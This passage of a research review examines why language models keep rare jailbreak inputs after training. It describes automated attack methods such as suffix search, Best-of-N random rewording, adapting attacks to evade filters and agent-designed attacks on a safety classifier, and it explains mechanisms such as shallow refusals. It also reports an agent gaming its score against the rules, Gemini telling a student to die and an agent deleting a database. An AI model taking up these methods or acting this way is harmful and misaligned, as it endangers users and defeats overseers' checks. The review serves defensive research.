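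Transfer also fails on newer models that act as agents. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. Injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. They also tested a black-box method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which an attacker model writes several versions of an injection, a judge scores the agent's reactions, and the program develops the promising versions further. On Qwen3-4B, this method succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for GCG. On GPT-5, it succeeded about 5% of the time.

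GCG performed worse than a method that used only the model's answers, even though GCG had access to the weights. Hofer and colleagues attribute this to unstable optimisation at reasonable computing budgets. More access gives a search better information, but the search can still perform worse if it doesn't use that information well.

### Filters for meaningless text

Most suffixes look like gibberish, so a developer could reject any input that does. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reported that a perplexity filter caught every suffix GCG produced. But an attacker who knows about the filter can search for suffixes that pass it. When the optimiser also had to keep perplexity low, its prompts almost always passed the simplest filter, and passed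 less reliably when the filter checked short stretches of text separately.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov et al., 2024) describes a filter built from counts of adjacent token pairs in a trillion tokens of text and set to let through 99.9% of ordinary writing. The filter stopped the standard suffix attacks. The researchers then adapted the attacks to use only token swaps that would pass the filter. Averaged over ten models, GCG's success rate fell from 28% with no filter to 24% with the filter and the adapted search. The rate fell from 89% to 82% for a random search over suffixes that was guided by output probabilities and combined with a handwritten template.

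A filter like this takes little compute and will stop people who paste in a suffix they found online, but it lowers the success rate of someone who can rerun the search by only a few percentage points.

### Random variation: Best-of-N

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested an attack that uses no optimisation. Their program randomly changes a request's spelling and capitalisation, sends the result, and repeats until the model gives a harmful answer or the tries run out. They used 159 harmful requests and checked by hand every answer that the automatic judge flagged. With up to 10,000 tries per request, they got harmful answers to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Claude received each request once, without the changes, it gave harmful answers to 0.6%. On GPT-4o, a run with 100 tries per request cost $9 and got harmful answers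 to half of the requests.

In tests of the strongest model from each of three companies, 500 tries with random changes to the text succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 tries with the original text. Random changes also worked at temperature zero, where resending the same text achieves almost nothing, but success rates there were lower by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro).

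When Hughes and colleagues resent prompts that had worked once, the prompts produced another harmful answer at temperature 1 only 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers conclude that the method exploits randomness rather than discovering reliable patterns, which seems too strong. If every variation of a request were equally likely to produce a harmful answer, a prompt that took about 1,000 tries to find would work again only about once in 1,000 resends. The averages mix easy and hard requests, so they aren't conclusive, but together with the results at temperature zero they suggest that some variations are much riskier than others.

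Requests that were hard to break on one model tended to be hard on the others too, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Models therefore seem to share hard and easy requests much more than they share bad wordings.

### Where the power law comes from

Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate after $N$ tries roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx aN^{-b}$$

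No single request behaves that way. Each try uses a fresh variation of the request, so every try has the same chance $p$ of breaking the model, equal to the mean query risk over the request's variations. The chance that all $N$ tries fail is $(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}$, which shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows.

The power law appears when requests with very different values of $p$ are averaged. Suppose half the requests have a 1-in-10 chance of breaking the model per try, a quarter have a 1-in-100 chance, an eighth have a 1-in-1,000 chance, and so on. The table compares this mixed set with one in which every request has a 1-in-100 chance.

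| Tries per request | Still unbroken, all requests at 1 in 100 | Still unbroken, mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | 37% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 16% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 8% |

In the uniform set, almost everything breaks between 10 and 1,000 tries. In the mixed set, from ten tries onwards, every tenfold increase in effort halves what is left. The easy requests go early, and a new group with a risk of about $1/N$ is always just about to break. Halving with each factor of ten is a power law with exponent $\log_{10}2\approx0.3$. More generally, if the density of requests near $p=0$ is about $c\,p^{\,b-1}$, then

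$$\int_0^1(1-p)^N f(p)\,dp\approx c\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a constant here. The exponent $b$ depends only on how the very small risks are distributed. (Hughes and colleagues fit the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is close to the unbroken share once most requests have broken.)

Because the success rate follows a regular curve as tries increase, Hughes and colleagues could use the first 1,000 tries to predict the rate on text after 10,000. Their average error was 4.4 percentage points, but their predictions were too low for the models that broke most often.

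Forecasts based on this mechanism could still go wrong. In a finite test set, the curve turns exponential once only the hardest request remains unbroken. If some requests can't be broken at all, the curve levels off at their share. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law, and that the switch to exponential behaviour that other researchers had reported could come from the datasets' limited size. Extrapolating by a factor of ten from 159 requests has worked reasonably well, but extrapolating by a factor of a thousand would be guesswork.

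The calculation also works only if the tries differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a deterministic model gives the same response to a fixed prompt every time, so 10,000 tries count as one. It recommends reporting how many responses were distinct.

### Splitting a budget between new inputs and repeated samples

GCG spends nearly all its computation on improving one prompt and then traditionally takes a single answer, while Best-of-N takes one answer from each of thousands of unimproved prompts. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, looked for the best mixture. An attacker with budget $B$ chooses the number of optimisation steps $T$ and the number of sampled answers $N$ so that

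$$T\,C_{\text{step}}+N\,C_{\text{answer}}\le B$$

Across the five attacks tested, one optimisation step took between 35 and 392 times as much compute as sampling one answer. For GCG, it took 92 times as much. A run of 250 GCG steps therefore takes about as much compute as sampling 23,000 answers, so sampling 50 answers at the end instead of one adds almost nothing to the total. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests on which GCG succeeded after 250 steps.

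| Model | One answer | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to return to refusing after a compliant start | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that acts on internal values | 2% | 11% |

As with plain repetition, the number of answers sampled changes which model looks safer. Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one answer but less safe with 50. Across their experiments, Beyer and colleagues raised attack success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same computation, or matched the old rates with as little as a hundredth of it.

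Resending the original requests, with no suffix, to Llama 3.1 8B 50 times broke 46% of them, compared with 37% for a full GCG run with a single answer, and used a tiny fraction of the compute. Beyer and colleagues also found that only GCG consistently produced prompts that worked better than its starting prompt, although one other method produced slight improvements. Some seemingly sophisticated attacks may owe much of their success to repeated attempts.

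Even GCG mostly made refusals rarer. Once the model stopped refusing, its answers were about as harmful late in the search as early on. This may be because the search's target rewards a compliant opening regardless of what follows. But an attack that used a judge's harm scores showed much the same pattern, and Beyer and colleagues couldn't explain why.

An attacker who can sample many answers doesn't need a prompt that works every time, so the search can instead aim to make the model's first token as unpredictable as possible. After only five steps and 50 answers, this target broke Llama 3.1 8B on 64% of the requests, compared with 46% for the usual target.

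### Searches that write readable prompts

Suffixes reveal little about what might go wrong in ordinary conversation, because no ordinary user would type one. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a model to write natural-language prompts that lead a target model to a chosen answer. The training had three stages:

1. They collected ordinary prompts and the target's answers, then trained the investigator on the pairs in reverse, so that it learned to guess a prompt from an answer.
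2. The investigator wrote several prompts for each desired answer. They compared these by how probable each made the answer, and trained the investigator towards the better ones by a form of reinforcement learning.
3. They repeated this while penalising prompts that earlier rounds already favoured. Without the penalty, the investigator tended to settle on asking the target to repeat a sentence.

Training the investigator takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once, and the investigator can then write prompts for new goals without a new search. With 25 prompts per request, it got Llama-3.1 8B, the model it had trained against, to give harmful answers to all 50 requests in a standard set. The same approach succeeded on 98% of requests with Llama-3.3 70B, 28% with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues warn that the automatic grader wrongly counts some answers as harmful.

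The investigator's starting data came from real chat logs, which may include jailbreaks that people wrote. With synthetic conversations instead, the investigator still succeeded on every request against its own target, but its success rate fell to zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its best result on GPT-4o fell to 8%. The transfer to closed models may therefore have depended on tricks that people had already invented.

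Li and colleagues used the same method to find questions that would lead the target to endorse common misconceptions. With 25 prompts for each misconception, the investigator succeeded for 85% of 3,600. For the belief that red makes bulls angry, the investigator wrote a question that anybody curious about bullfighting might ask, about which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull. The target's answer included the claim that the cape's colour helps to stimulate the animal's instinct to charge.

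More recent investigators generalise further. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) reports that training on only eight harmful behaviours led to substantial success on 39 others, with a single try per prompt. One explanation it considers is that related behaviours form a natural curriculum, in which practice on the easy ones helps with the hard ones.

Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool from October 2025, extends the search from single prompts to whole conversations. A researcher describes a concern in plain language, and an auditor model plays the user, invents the setting and simulates any tools the target model tries to use. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcripts for traits such as deception, so people need to read only the most concerning ones.

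Petri is useful for exploring many concerns at once. Anthropic built Bloom, released two months later, to measure one behaviour in more depth. Given a description of the behaviour, Bloom generates many scenarios that might bring it out, runs them, and reports the share in which it appeared. Because a model wrote these scenarios to provoke the behaviour, that share can't be multiplied by a chatbot's daily traffic to predict how often users will meet the problem, though it can help to compare two models on the same scenarios.

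### Searching for better searches

*Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to design the search procedure, which people had done for all the methods above. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 published white-box attack methods with their scores. It then wrote a new algorithm, tested it under a fixed computing budget and studied the result, repeating this for about 100 rounds.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that developers can use to classify messages as safe or unsafe. The researchers ran the agent twice, independently, and tested its algorithms on 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agent had not seen. The best algorithm from the first run made the model classify 75% of the requests as safe, and the best from the second run 80%, compared with 47.5% for the best published method.

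In another experiment, the agent practised on three unrelated models, where the task was to make them output random sequences of tokens. The resulting algorithm was then tested on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model whose developers had trained it to resist prompt injection. The goal was harmless, to make the model print one fixed word. The algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best older method succeeded on 82%, even after automatic tuning of its settings.

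The 80% success rate is probably somewhat too high. There were only 40 requests, so each one changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, and the researchers chose each run's best algorithm using the same requests on which they reported its success rate. But the gap is large, it appeared in both runs, and an agent built on another company's model, Kimi K2.6, did about as well as Claude in the random-token experiment.

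The agents mostly recombined and tuned published ideas, but this was enough to beat every older method in the comparison, and agents have improved since. When Claude started with GCG alone instead of the full library, its best loss on the random-token task was 2.12 instead of 0.12. In one run, after it ran out of real improvements, it began to game its score by using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds, which didn't help on the held-out requests. The attacks still need the target's weights, so they threaten open models most directly.

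### What a search proves

A successful search proves that the model can fail, because it finds at least one input with a query risk above zero. Anyone with the same model can check this by running the input, without trusting the search that found it.

As Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, finding an input that elicits a failure does not by itself establish how often the failure occurs. Resampling the model's responses to the prompt shows how reliably it works, but the samples must be fresh because the search selected the prompt for having succeeded. Resampling doesn't measure how often users will send such a prompt. An attack success rate counts a particular 20-token suffix that effectively no one would type by accident the same as a question about matadors, which many people may ask.

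A search that finds nothing proves much less. If 100 independent runs of a search all fail, then by the rule for clean tests the chance that another run succeeds is probably below 3%. That limit applies only to the same method with the same budget, and an attacker can change both. Meade and colleagues ran GCG directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat and raised its rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. They concluded that models trained in this way are extremely hard to jailbreak. Boreiko and colleagues later tested a 13B Llama-2 model with the random search and handwritten template, and got harmful answers to 96% of their requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, but those differences can hardly explain so large a gap. GCG had failed to find bad inputs that existed.

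A search that finds nothing is more informative if testers first check that it can find faults they already know about. If it misses a jailbreak planted in the model, its failure to find others is very little evidence that there are none.

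## Why does training leave such inputs behind?

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad its answers are, averaged over the training inputs. If $\ell(x)$ is the loss on input $x$, each adjustment follows the gradient of the average:

$$\begin{aligned}\nabla L&=\sum_x D(x)\,\nabla\ell(x)\\ D(x^*)=10^{-6}\;&\Rightarrow\;\text{contribution of }x^*=10^{-6}\,\nabla\ell(x^*)\end{aligned}$$

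Here $x^*$ is an input that appears once in a million prompts. Even if its gradient is a thousand times the usual size, it adds only a thousandth of a typical gradient to the total. In a run of 100,000 prompts, $x^*$ also has a 90% chance of never appearing. The Alignment Research Center says it studies tail risk because training for average performance can fail to control the probability of rare, very harmful events.

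The absence of these inputs from the training data can't be the whole explanation. Most harmful requests that users type aren't in the training data word for word, but models still refuse nearly all of them, because changing the weights for one input also changes the answers to similar inputs. It is harder to explain why this effect reaches some inputs and not others.

### When every answer earns the same reward

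Developers usually teach refusal in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected reinforcement learning gradient for an input is close to zero when the model's answers to it all earn about the same reward, even a low one.

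A simple case shows why. Suppose a safe answer earns 1 and a harmful answer earns 0, and let $z$ be the log-odds of a harmful answer, so that $q=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The expected reward is $1-q$, and

$$\frac{d}{dz}(1-q)=-q(1-q)$$

If the model fails on one in a million samples for an input, the push towards safety from reward-based training is only about one in a million. The push is just as weak if the model fails on all but one in a million, because there is almost never a safe answer to reward. Supervised fine-tuning on a refusal gives a push of size $q$, the probability of failure, so it can correct an input on which the model always fails, but only if somebody has found that input and added it to the training data.

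Razin and colleagues found many such inputs in three of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, both tiny by current standards. Adam, the usual optimiser, didn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so inputs with constant rewards still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. A little supervised fine-tuning helped. The theorem establishes one way bad inputs can survive training, but since these weren't safety tasks, the experiments don't show how many survive for this reason.

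### Conflicting goals and gaps in coverage

In *Jailbroken*, an early systematic account of jailbreaks, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes and built attacks to test them.

Wei and colleagues named one cause competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set the first two aims against the third. In one attack, the prompt told GPT-4 to open its answer with a cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and text that starts so agreeably rarely turns into a refusal. When they replaced the agreement with a plain greeting, the attack stopped producing harmful answers. Another attack listed rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. When they reversed the rules, no prompt in the test set produced a harmful answer.

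The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining, the first stage of training, covers a much wider variety of text than safety training does. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had evidently learned to read Base64, and it answered encoded requests that it would have refused in plain English.

Attacks built on these ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts tested, including all 32 in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, even an inaccurate one. The results on those 32 matter most because developers had used examples like them to guide safety training. Training against a request evidently didn't protect the model from the same request in a different form.

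These experiments used models from 2023, and current models may well handle both disguises. The evidence for competing objectives is good, because small changes to the attack removed its effect. Mismatched generalisation is harder to test. Almost any failure can be explained afterwards as a gap in coverage, so a fair test has to predict the gap in advance. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) predicted that a model that resists several attack techniques one at a time may fail when an attacker combines them, and it reports that compound attacks confirmed this. If that result holds, there are many gaps, because 20 techniques make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

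### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Safety training can also cover only the start of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. They then forced the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, to start its answers with a short apology and refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only the first few words of its answers, because the base model has already learned from ordinary text to continue a refusal once it has begun.

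Qi and colleagues tested whether real safety training takes this shortcut by feeding harmful answers to the base and safety-trained models and comparing their predictions for each next token. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers forced the safety-trained models to start with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the forced opening grew longer.

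The average loss explains this too. The model predicts each token from the request plus the answer so far, and safety training very rarely includes a harmful request followed by half a harmful answer. People don't naturally write examples that start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never reaches the later tokens of a harmful answer. This would explain why suffix searches can work by targeting only a compliant opening, and why resending a request thousands of times works, since one of the answers eventually begins by complying.

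Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave a further reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. They proved that the gradient at a position shrinks as the base model becomes certain of the next token. But in their measurements on two Llama models, the probability of the next token levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. At 0.5, their bound is looser than a limit that holds for any probability distribution, so the theorem describes the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in practice.

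Their attack matters more for explaining why these inputs remain after training. When they inserted a short harmful phrase at a random point in a refusal, the model often continued from the phrase instead of returning to the refusal, even when it had already been refusing at length. Making the opening refusal longer therefore isn't enough. The model also has to learn to recover from a harmful phrase wherever it occurs.

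The basic finding has held up, but the shallowness isn't inevitable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the shallowness as a known property of current models, but found that training a model to assess the request before answering spreads the effect over the whole assessment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, between positions 20 and 100 of the answer, a model trained in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as one trained with the standard method.

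### A narrow internal signal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the step inside the model that turns a harmful request into a refusal. They ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the internal values (a long list of numbers at each layer), and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction $r$ in the space of internal values. They could then erase it from any internal state $x$:

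$$x'=x-\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}x)$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. With the direction erased, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. With $r$ added instead, they refused harmless ones, and Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

A meaningless suffix may make a model comply with a harmful request by weakening its refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat with no suffix, a random suffix and an adversarial suffix. The refusal signal stayed strong with the random suffix, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of a harmless request. The parts of the network that normally attend to the request had shifted their attention to the suffix. The experiment covered only one adversarial suffix and one small model.

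Later work has corrected the claim that there is only one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the directions for 11 kinds of refusal differ but share a common core. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues separated a signal for harmfulness from the signal for refusal in 2025, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly found that as a harmful answer went on, the internal values at specially inserted tokens distinguished it more clearly from harmless text.

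So the model often has the information it needs to refuse, but the link between that information and its answer is weak. Five dimensions are still few in a space of thousands. Different attacks also seem to exploit the same weakness. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a direction from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make other classes less effective. However, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, still describe the mechanisms behind jailbreaks as poorly understood.

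### Tokens the model hardly saw

Under-trained tokens are the clearest example of inputs that training missed. The tokenizer, a program separate from the model, splits text into tokens. Developers often build its vocabulary from different data than they use to train the model, so some tokens in the vocabulary almost never appear in training. One of them, " SolidGoldMagikarp", became notorious for causing bizarre answers.

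Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed an automatic way to find these tokens. Many models use separate vectors for input and output tokens. If a token never occurs in the training inputs, its input vector gets no gradient, so it stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero. Land and Bartolo therefore looked for unusually short vectors (or, in models that share one set of vectors, for vectors resembling those of unused tokens). They then tested each suspect token with repetitive prompts that would make the model output an ordinary token with high probability, and confirmed the suspect as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%.

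The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-2 XL had 67, while GPT-J, which uses the same tokenizer but different training data, had 200. GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the tokenizer from the model's own training data, had only 10. OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could check that their indicators closely tracked how often each token occurred in it.

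Such a token usually produces garbled or invented text rather than dangerous instructions, although *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) also lists outputs that violate a model's policies. Developers haven't eliminated the problem. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes repairing it in finished models by splitting the affected text into different tokens.

### The geometric argument from image models

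Researchers who study image classifiers have an explanation that doesn't depend on how the model was trained. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to every number in an image and suppose that the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy versions wrong, with $\mu$ below one half. However the errors are arranged, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is then at most

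$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\mu=1\%$, this is $2.33\sigma$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the noise itself has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx388\sigma$. The nearest error is therefore typically at least 167 times closer than the original image.

The reason is easiest to see when the errors fill one side of a flat boundary. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects whether an image crosses it, and that component has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. If 1% of noisy images fall on the wrong side, the boundary lies $2.33\sigma$ from the centre. The theorem shows that no other arrangement with the same error rate keeps the errors farther from the centre.

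Lowering the error rate helps only a little. Cutting it from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the theoretical limit on the distance to the nearest error from $2.33\sigma$ to just $4.75\sigma$. Ford and colleagues tested five image models and found distances close to this limit. In the two-dimensional slices they drew, errors found by random noise and errors found by an attacker lay in the same connected region.

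The theorem doesn't carry over directly to text. Nobody can add a little Gaussian noise to a word, and as *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out, it isn't clear how to measure the distance between two sentences. There is a version for discrete inputs, which counts the positions where two sequences differ. The version in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) implies that if a share $\mu$ of random $n$-token texts are errors, at least half of all such texts lie within

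$$b=\sqrt{n\ln(2/\mu)}$$

token changes of an error. For $\mu=1\%$, that is 23 changes in a text of 100 tokens, or 230 in a text of 10,000.

Replacing 23 tokens in 100 usually produces a different request, so the result is weak evidence about short prompts. It also assumes that tokens are independent of one another, which would make the text gibberish. Restricting inputs to realistic ones can matter a great deal even for images. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found 90% fewer adversarial errors when they kept the altered images within the range of natural ones for their task. Given the geometric argument, it is unsurprising that a low error rate coexists with nearby errors, but only experiments with rewording can show that this happens in ordinary language.

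### Can some prompt always bring out a behaviour?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, approached text from another angle. In the short version of their theorem, if a model has any non-zero probability of a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out. The full theorem needs more than that. It treats the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture of an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one:

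$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (bad) to +1 (good), and the theorem has three conditions:

- The weight $\alpha$ of the ill-behaved component is above zero.
- The ill-behaved component has an average score of $\gamma$ or lower, with $\gamma$ below zero, whatever the prompt.
- The two components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from $P_-$, each new sentence is, on average, more than $\beta$ better predicted by $P_-$ than by $P_+$, measured in log-probability.

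There is then a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log4\right)$$

The proof works like Bayesian updating. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the ill-behaved component are $\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$. Each sentence that $P_-$ would be likely to produce and $P_+$ would not multiplies these odds by roughly $e^{\beta}$, so a few such sentences can outweigh even a tiny $\alpha$. Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments on Llama models that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 18 to 30 and $\beta$ is 5 to 20. With $\beta=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, five sentences are enough when $\alpha$ is about one in 66 million. Making $\alpha$ 160,000 times smaller raises that to only seven.

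A non-zero $\alpha$ is easy to satisfy, because language models give almost every string some probability. The argument therefore depends on the other two conditions, which nobody has shown to hold for a real model and a catastrophic behaviour. If the components become harder to tell apart as the prompt grows, the prompt may need to be much longer, and if the total evidence it can supply is limited, the odds may never favour the ill-behaved component. The guarantee also fails if the ill-behaved component behaves well after some prompts. A strict limit on prompt length can also rule out the bad prompt that the theorem guarantees. The model could still be unsafe in these cases, because a search might find a bad prompt even though the theorem no longer guarantees one.

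The experiments are suggestive, but the behaviour they tested was mild. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the true components, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat on disagreeable statements and used its text to prompt the original model, which took on the behaviour after a few sentences. They also conjecture that safety training lowers $\alpha$ and raises $\beta$, which would make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) avoids the mixture assumption by studying which parts of a network can produce every possible output from some input. But it treats inputs as continuous, so the input that produces a given output may not correspond to any text.

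### Which failures can developers patch?

Fixing one bad input achieves little if many others remain. The proposed explanations differ in how many bad inputs they predict and in whether one fix can work for all of them.

| Cause | Failures it predicts | Effect of fixing one find |
|---|---|---|
| Under-trained tokens | Isolated tokens from a finite vocabulary | Removes that fault |
| Gaps in safety coverage | Whole encodings, styles or combinations of techniques | Helps if the training spreads across the gap |
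| Competing objectives | Any prompt that makes refusal conflict with another aim | Small |
| Shallow refusals | Any route past the opening refusal | Small, unless training reaches later tokens |
| Narrow refusal signal | Any text that weakens the signal enough | Small |

Only under-trained tokens are clearly isolated inputs, and a developer can check the whole vocabulary for them. The other causes all predict regions of bad inputs. Wolf and colleagues' theory also predicts regions, because under an additional condition on variance, most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the ill-behaved component elicit the bad behavior. With the values they measured for agreeableness, 90% of such prompts do so once they are longer than five sentences.

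Bad inputs can form a region inside the model even when their wordings look unrelated to a reader. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above some threshold, and every change of wording moves the signal up or down a little. The wordings that end up below the threshold may have no visible similarity, yet they all fail for the same reason. This picture fits the rewording experiments, where one near-synonym could change a model's behaviour and nobody could predict which wordings were bad. It also fits Ball, Hasrati and colleagues' finding that a suffix's effect on the model's internal state helps to predict whether the suffix will carry over to another request.

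If most bad inputs arise this way, blocking them one at a time is nearly hopeless, but a change that strengthens the signal or makes refusals deeper could remove many at once. Retraining on a discovered input may fix the whole region around it or only that wording. To find out which, a developer can write new variants of the input after the fix, keep them out of training, and compare their query risk on the model before and after the fix.

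## What have rare failures looked like in ordinary use?

If training leaves bad inputs behind and people send billions of messages a day, some of them will come across a bad input without looking for one. News reports offer plenty of candidates, but many of these turn out to be jailbreaks, tests, or faults that affected everybody. For an incident to count as a rare-input failure, it should meet four conditions:

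- The model was deployed, so people were using it for real tasks or conversations.
- Nobody was trying to make it fail.
- Similar inputs normally went well.
- The harm was serious or could easily have been.

The third condition is the hardest to check, because the news doesn't cover inputs that a model handles well. The table applies the test to six well-known cases.

| Case | Deployed? | No attacker? | Similar inputs went well? | Serious? |
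|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's message to a student | Yes | Apparently | Almost certainly | Could have been |
| ChatGPT in very long conversations | Yes | Yes | In short conversations; unclear in long ones | Yes |
| Replit's deleted database | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | No | Yes | Unclear | Could have been |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes |
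| Claude Mythos 5 in a UK test | No | Yes | No | Could have been |

### A homework question to Gemini

In November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was using Gemini, Google's chatbot, for coursework on the problems of ageing adults. After many ordinary exchanges, he pasted in a true-or-false question about children who live with their grandparents. Gemini replied that he was a burden on society and asked him to die.

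CBS News interviewed the student and printed Google's explanation. Google said that language models sometimes give "non-sensical" responses, that this one had broken its policies, and that the company had taken action to prevent similar outputs. The message was nonsensical only in that it had nothing to do with the question. It was fluent and clearly addressed to a human reader.

Google's explanation also doesn't show whether the fault was diffuse or concentrated. Google could have found out by replaying the conversation a few thousand times, but it published no such test. Outsiders could read the conversation through a public link the student had shared, but they didn't have the hidden instructions or the sampling settings.

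This is the clearest rare-input failure of the six. The visible conversation contains no attempt to provoke the model. If even one homework question in 10,000 had produced such a message, many more students would surely have complained. The student told CBS that the message might have pushed someone over the edge if they were alone and already thinking about self-harm.

### Very long conversations with ChatGPT

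*Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI's August 2025 statement about users in distress, said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, it said, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates the safeguards.

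On the same day, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and has said in court that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if it did, other replies could still have helped him plan his death.

Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened, because small risks add up over hundreds of replies. According to OpenAI's statement, the risk per reply also rises as the conversation gets longer. The model's input for each reply is the whole conversation so far, and nearly every long conversation is unique, so developers can test only a tiny fraction of them in advance.

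In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares were about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. With the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in 2026, the same shares would be 1.8 million and 840,000.

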